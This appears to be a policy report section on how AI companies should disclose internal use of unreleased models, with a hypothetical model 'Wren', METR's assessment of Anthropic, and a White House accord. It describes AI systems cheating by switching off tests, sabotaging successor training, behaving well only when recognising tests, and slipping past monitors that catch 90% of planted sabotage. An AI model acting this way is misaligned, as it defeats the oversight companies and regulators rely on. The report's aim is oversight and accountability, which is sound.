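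The company can test for a harmful motive by giving the model a seemingly unwatched chance to act against the company's interests. It would also report cases of cheating and any worrying behaviour in everyday use, however minor. Serious misbehaviour by another company's model counts too, because developers train their models in similar ways. Under that rule, after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, every other developer would have had to explain why its own agents would not do the same.

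Evidence about opportunity includes what the model can change without permission, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch. In the most demanding test, the company trains a model to attempt sabotage and checks whether its safeguards stop the model. Anthropic already trains such models for this purpose.

The company has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public, not that the risk is zero. This standard suits misuse by insiders better than sabotage. A customer's chatbot cannot edit Larkfield's training code, so its safety record is weak evidence of what Wren might do with access to that code. The standard also becomes easier to meet whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model.

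Two smaller rules in the guide may do more to make reports honest. A company must present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, and it must explain why it left out any listed kind of evidence. The second rule would require a company to give a reason for skipping an awkward test, whereas under California's law it would have nothing to summarise.

### Fifteen questions and four priorities

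Charnock and colleagues ask for answers rather than an argument. Their list has 15 questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's internal AI use it accounts for
- **Usage:** what work it does, how long it runs without human direction, and how people review its changes to the training process
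- **Safeguards:** what protections exist, how the company has tested them, and how the model does on tests for misalignment
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, what rules staff follow, how the company responds to worrying behaviour, and how often it reviews all this

For companies unwilling to answer everything, they suggest starting with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
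2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number and bears directly on whether a model could corrupt its successor. But none of the four questions covers who has access, which even the shortest list should include. A company could answer all four without mentioning that thousands of contractors were using a model with its filters off, as happened at Anthropic.

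Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents and said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic said that staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues take these examples as evidence that high-level answers place little burden on companies. They are right, but each company chose what to reveal and when, so the examples don't provide a basis for comparing companies.

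### Which models the reports cover, and when

The proposals differ most in which models they cover. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems riskier than anything the company has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

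Suppose Larkfield uses its public model for a year to write training data for the next one. The 15 questions would cover that work, but the guide probably would not, unless staff ran the model with wider access or fewer safeguards than customers get. The broader definition is better for sabotage, because a flaw in the training data does the same damage whether or not the model that planted it is on sale. It makes sense to concentrate on models that exceed what is already public when the concern is theft or misuse by insiders.

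Both groups want a new report after a significant change and at least one roughly every three months. Delaney and colleagues allow 14 days for the update after a change that undermines the previous safety case. Twenty researchers start using Wren on 24 May, so Larkfield would have until 7 June to report. Larkfield opens Wren to 400 staff on 8 June, which gives the model many more opportunities to do harm, so a second report would be due by 22 June. If nothing important changed after that, the next would be due by 22 September.

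Charnock and colleagues set no grace period and count 90 days between reports. If Larkfield reported on 8 June, it would have to report again by 6 September.

Fourteen days is a long time when a model may spend only six weeks in internal use. A safety case is meant to justify the decision to use the model, so the argument should be ready before researchers start using it. The company could then use the two weeks to tidy the document for officials.

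The burden of frequent reporting is a fair objection, and neither group estimates it in money or staff time. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when the company lists all its internal models and sets up a process. Later reports could reuse test results and documents the company already has. Under the guide, a report for a quarter with few changes would need little more than a statement that the earlier argument still holds, with new figures for things like access and security incidents. The company could keep relying on an expensive study of whether a model helps people make weapons until capabilities had risen significantly.

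The burden would be heavier at a company that changes its models every week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates could tempt developers to rush them. The guide excludes minor changes, such as one new tool or a revised set of instructions, and relies on the quarterly report to cover the combined effect of many small changes.

### A sample report on Wren

Suppose Larkfield files a report on 22 June 2027, two weeks after opening Wren to 400 staff, and concludes that Wren adds little risk. The table draws on both proposals. All the figures are invented.

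| Subject | Public part | Confidential part |
|---|---|---|
| What Wren can do | Clearly better at AI research than any model Larkfield sells, and similar in biology and hacking | Scored 67.75 on Larkfield's test of research skill on 19 June, against 52 for its best public model |
| What it does | Writes and runs experiments, edits training code | 2,000 copies, each working alone for up to nine hours; wrote 11% of the training data for the next model |
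| Human review | Software checks every change to training code, and people check some | People check 31% of the changes |
| Signs of a harmful motive | Wren sometimes cheats to finish a task; no sign of hidden long-term aims | 14 cases of cheating in four weeks, including 3 in which Wren switched off a test, with transcripts |
| Monitoring | A second model watches every session | The monitor caught 45 of 50 planted acts of sabotage and wrongly flagged 1% of honest changes |
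| Response to an alarm | Larkfield pauses the copy involved and investigates | Who can stop all 2,000 copies, how quickly, and what would make them do it |
| Insiders | Larkfield vets staff and logs their use | 12 of the 400 users have a version that doesn't refuse requests; 5 people can copy the weights; 2 broke access rules |
| Best argument against the conclusion | Wren may have behaved well because it recognised the tests | Wren mentioned a possible test in 18% of the transcripts Larkfield examined |

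An official could use the confidential figures to estimate risks. For example, the monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage. If Wren made ten attempts, and the monitor had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.9^10). But the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one. Larkfield's safety therefore depends heavily on what it does after the first alarm. Pausing one copy might not be enough if the other 1,999 keep running.

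False alarms matter too. If Wren proposes 6,000 code changes a day and all are harmless, the monitor will wrongly flag 60. Staff who check 60 harmless changes every day may start approving flagged changes without reading them. An official could ask how long staff spend on each one.

The 90% figure comes from only 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Real sabotage might also look quite different from the acts Larkfield planted.

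Someone who saw only the public part could do none of this. They would learn that Wren exists, is better at research than anything on sale and sometimes cheats, but not that the monitor misses one act of sabotage in ten. The public part would still disclose far more than Larkfield has to tell the public now.

### What companies have reason to keep secret

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for a confidential part. Competitors could use a public report to learn about a new training run long before release, or to find out where in the training process a company uses its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give such details to regulators and auditors first and publish some of them after a short delay. Where exact figures would reveal too much, a company could publish a summary or a relative measure.

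A public report might also put pressure on rivals. If Larkfield announced that it had moved half its computing to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would share such figures only with regulators or with outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. This would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because AI companies already watch each other closely and a rival could guess at the shift from Larkfield's hiring or its next release.

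The security objection is strongest for insider threats. A list of who can copy the weights or what the monitors miss would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues therefore put the whole discussion of insiders in a separate confidential annex, and compare it to the results of penetration tests, which companies rarely publish. They add that a misbehaving model might read the report, so a company should consider what its own AI systems could learn from the public version.

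Embarrassment is harder to deal with, because a company that must publish bad findings has a reason not to look for them, as Charnock and colleagues concede. Reporting in confidence helps, but the findings may still alarm the regulator. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding problems early is in the company's own interest, which is probably true over several years but less obviously true in the week before a launch.

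These are good reasons to split a report into a public part and a confidential part, but poor reasons to withhold the confidential part from officials. The drawback of splitting it is that the public has to trust whoever reads the confidential part, and that reader has to be able to tell whether it is accurate.

### Which claims an outsider could check

Charnock and colleagues admit that the reports they propose would be hard to verify, because a developer could understate its risks if nobody else had access to its models and systems. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. This is too hopeful, because the record hurts a company only if something reveals that it understated the risks, which may never happen if the model is used only internally.

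Some of Larkfield's claims would be easy to check with the right access. An auditor could count the 400 users in the access logs in an afternoon, and could sample changes to the training code to check whether people had reviewed 31% of them.

Checking the monitor takes more skill, but outsiders have done similar work. David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine before release. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases to show that outsiders can improve a company's safeguards. The cases also show that a company's account of its safeguards can be wrong without the company knowing.

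Nobody can yet verify that Wren has no harmful motive. An outsider could read the transcripts, repeat the tests and look for evidence that Larkfield overlooked. But if Wren behaves well only when it recognises a test, the outsider's tests may miss a harmful motive for the same reason as Larkfield's.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to check a company's internal progress. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data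 on test scores, training computing, headcount and the use of AI.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. It therefore checked Anthropic's records and the company's interpretation of them, but not the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures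 from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, because people can finish their own tasks much sooner and still have to wait for a training run.

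The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog this report has cited as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fit once METR added the internal models, and the estimate rose from around 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR placed an unreleased model on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. A company could report that date with almost no effort, but neither proposal's list includes it.

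### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR reported its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

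According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress. METR said it had seen no clear bottleneck, but readers cannot examine its reasons. This is a serious loss because anyone forecasting the next year would want to know whether a shortage of chips or slow experiments will soon limit the gains.

Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

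That defence is partly persuasive, because a public explanation of how to double the pace of AI research might well help others do it. But it does not explain why officials should not see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would get the material only once, while a regular duty to file it would also get the next set, provided the office receiving it could keep it safe and had someone able to understand it. That last condition would be hard to meet, because both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

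### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic also let METR compare the public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than double, so readers could reasonably conclude that the company was still some way below its early warning threshold.

The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

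METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement may have been accurate, and a rule against false statements, like California's, would do little about it. The guide's rule on uncertainty would do more. Delaney and colleagues want companies to state their uncertainty and put bounds on it where they can. A sentence giving the central estimate and a plausible range would have shown readers how close the company was.

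Uncertainty about how much of the speedup AI caused makes the threshold even harder to apply. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in METR's October estimate, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is below two, but two is well within the margin of error. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

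METR could find the discrepancy only because it had both versions, but a careful reader can spot a poor argument from the report alone. In an earlier review in May 2026, for example, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because a small staff survey with loosely framed questions was weak evidence of the overall risk.

A reader who has only the document cannot tell whether its facts are right. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish offers weaker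 assurance than one who doesn't, even when the company grants it. METR expected better terms in future, and the November assessment suggests it got them.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models. It has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have given it access and free use too. The access probably matters more to METR's independence than the free use does, because METR cannot do this kind of work unless a company grants access, and a company that dislikes one assessment can decline the next.

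### The White House Accord

A federal agreement may soon bring more outsiders into AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future systems smarter than people. Mascellino (2026) summarises the commitments in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

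The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists what each company has promised. (Stan names SpaceX where the newsletter has xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company will do |
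|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety team of its own to keep watch on its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

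None of these commitments mentions unreleased models or release, so they could cover internal use. A team that monitors "model safety" could start with the models its colleagues use every day, and controls on how a company works are a natural way to deal with sabotage and insider misuse. But a company could also meet every deadline with a team and an auditor who look only at products.

The auditor's instructions will largely determine whether an audit is useful for checking internal use. To check a model like Wren, the auditor would need a list of every model in internal use, the access logs, and permission to test the monitors. A company that left internal models out of the contract would still meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor.

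The deadlines cover hiring the auditors but, as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The five commitments also do not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The companies have promised to announce only their plan for technical controls. Illinois's audits will produce a public summary, but they do not begin until 2028, so auditors under the accord could be at work a year earlier.

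Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a date would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not be fined. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the commitments into binding regulation. If it does, the simplest improvement would be to add the words "including models in internal use" to the auditor's task.

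Finding enough competent auditors may be harder than writing the rule. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for most of a quarter. Doing the same at all six companies every quarter would take about 15 people working full time, which the companies could easily afford. But the people who understand this research well enough to audit it are the ones AI companies most want to hire, and an auditor hoping for a job at Larkfield next year may be reluctant to call its safety case weak.
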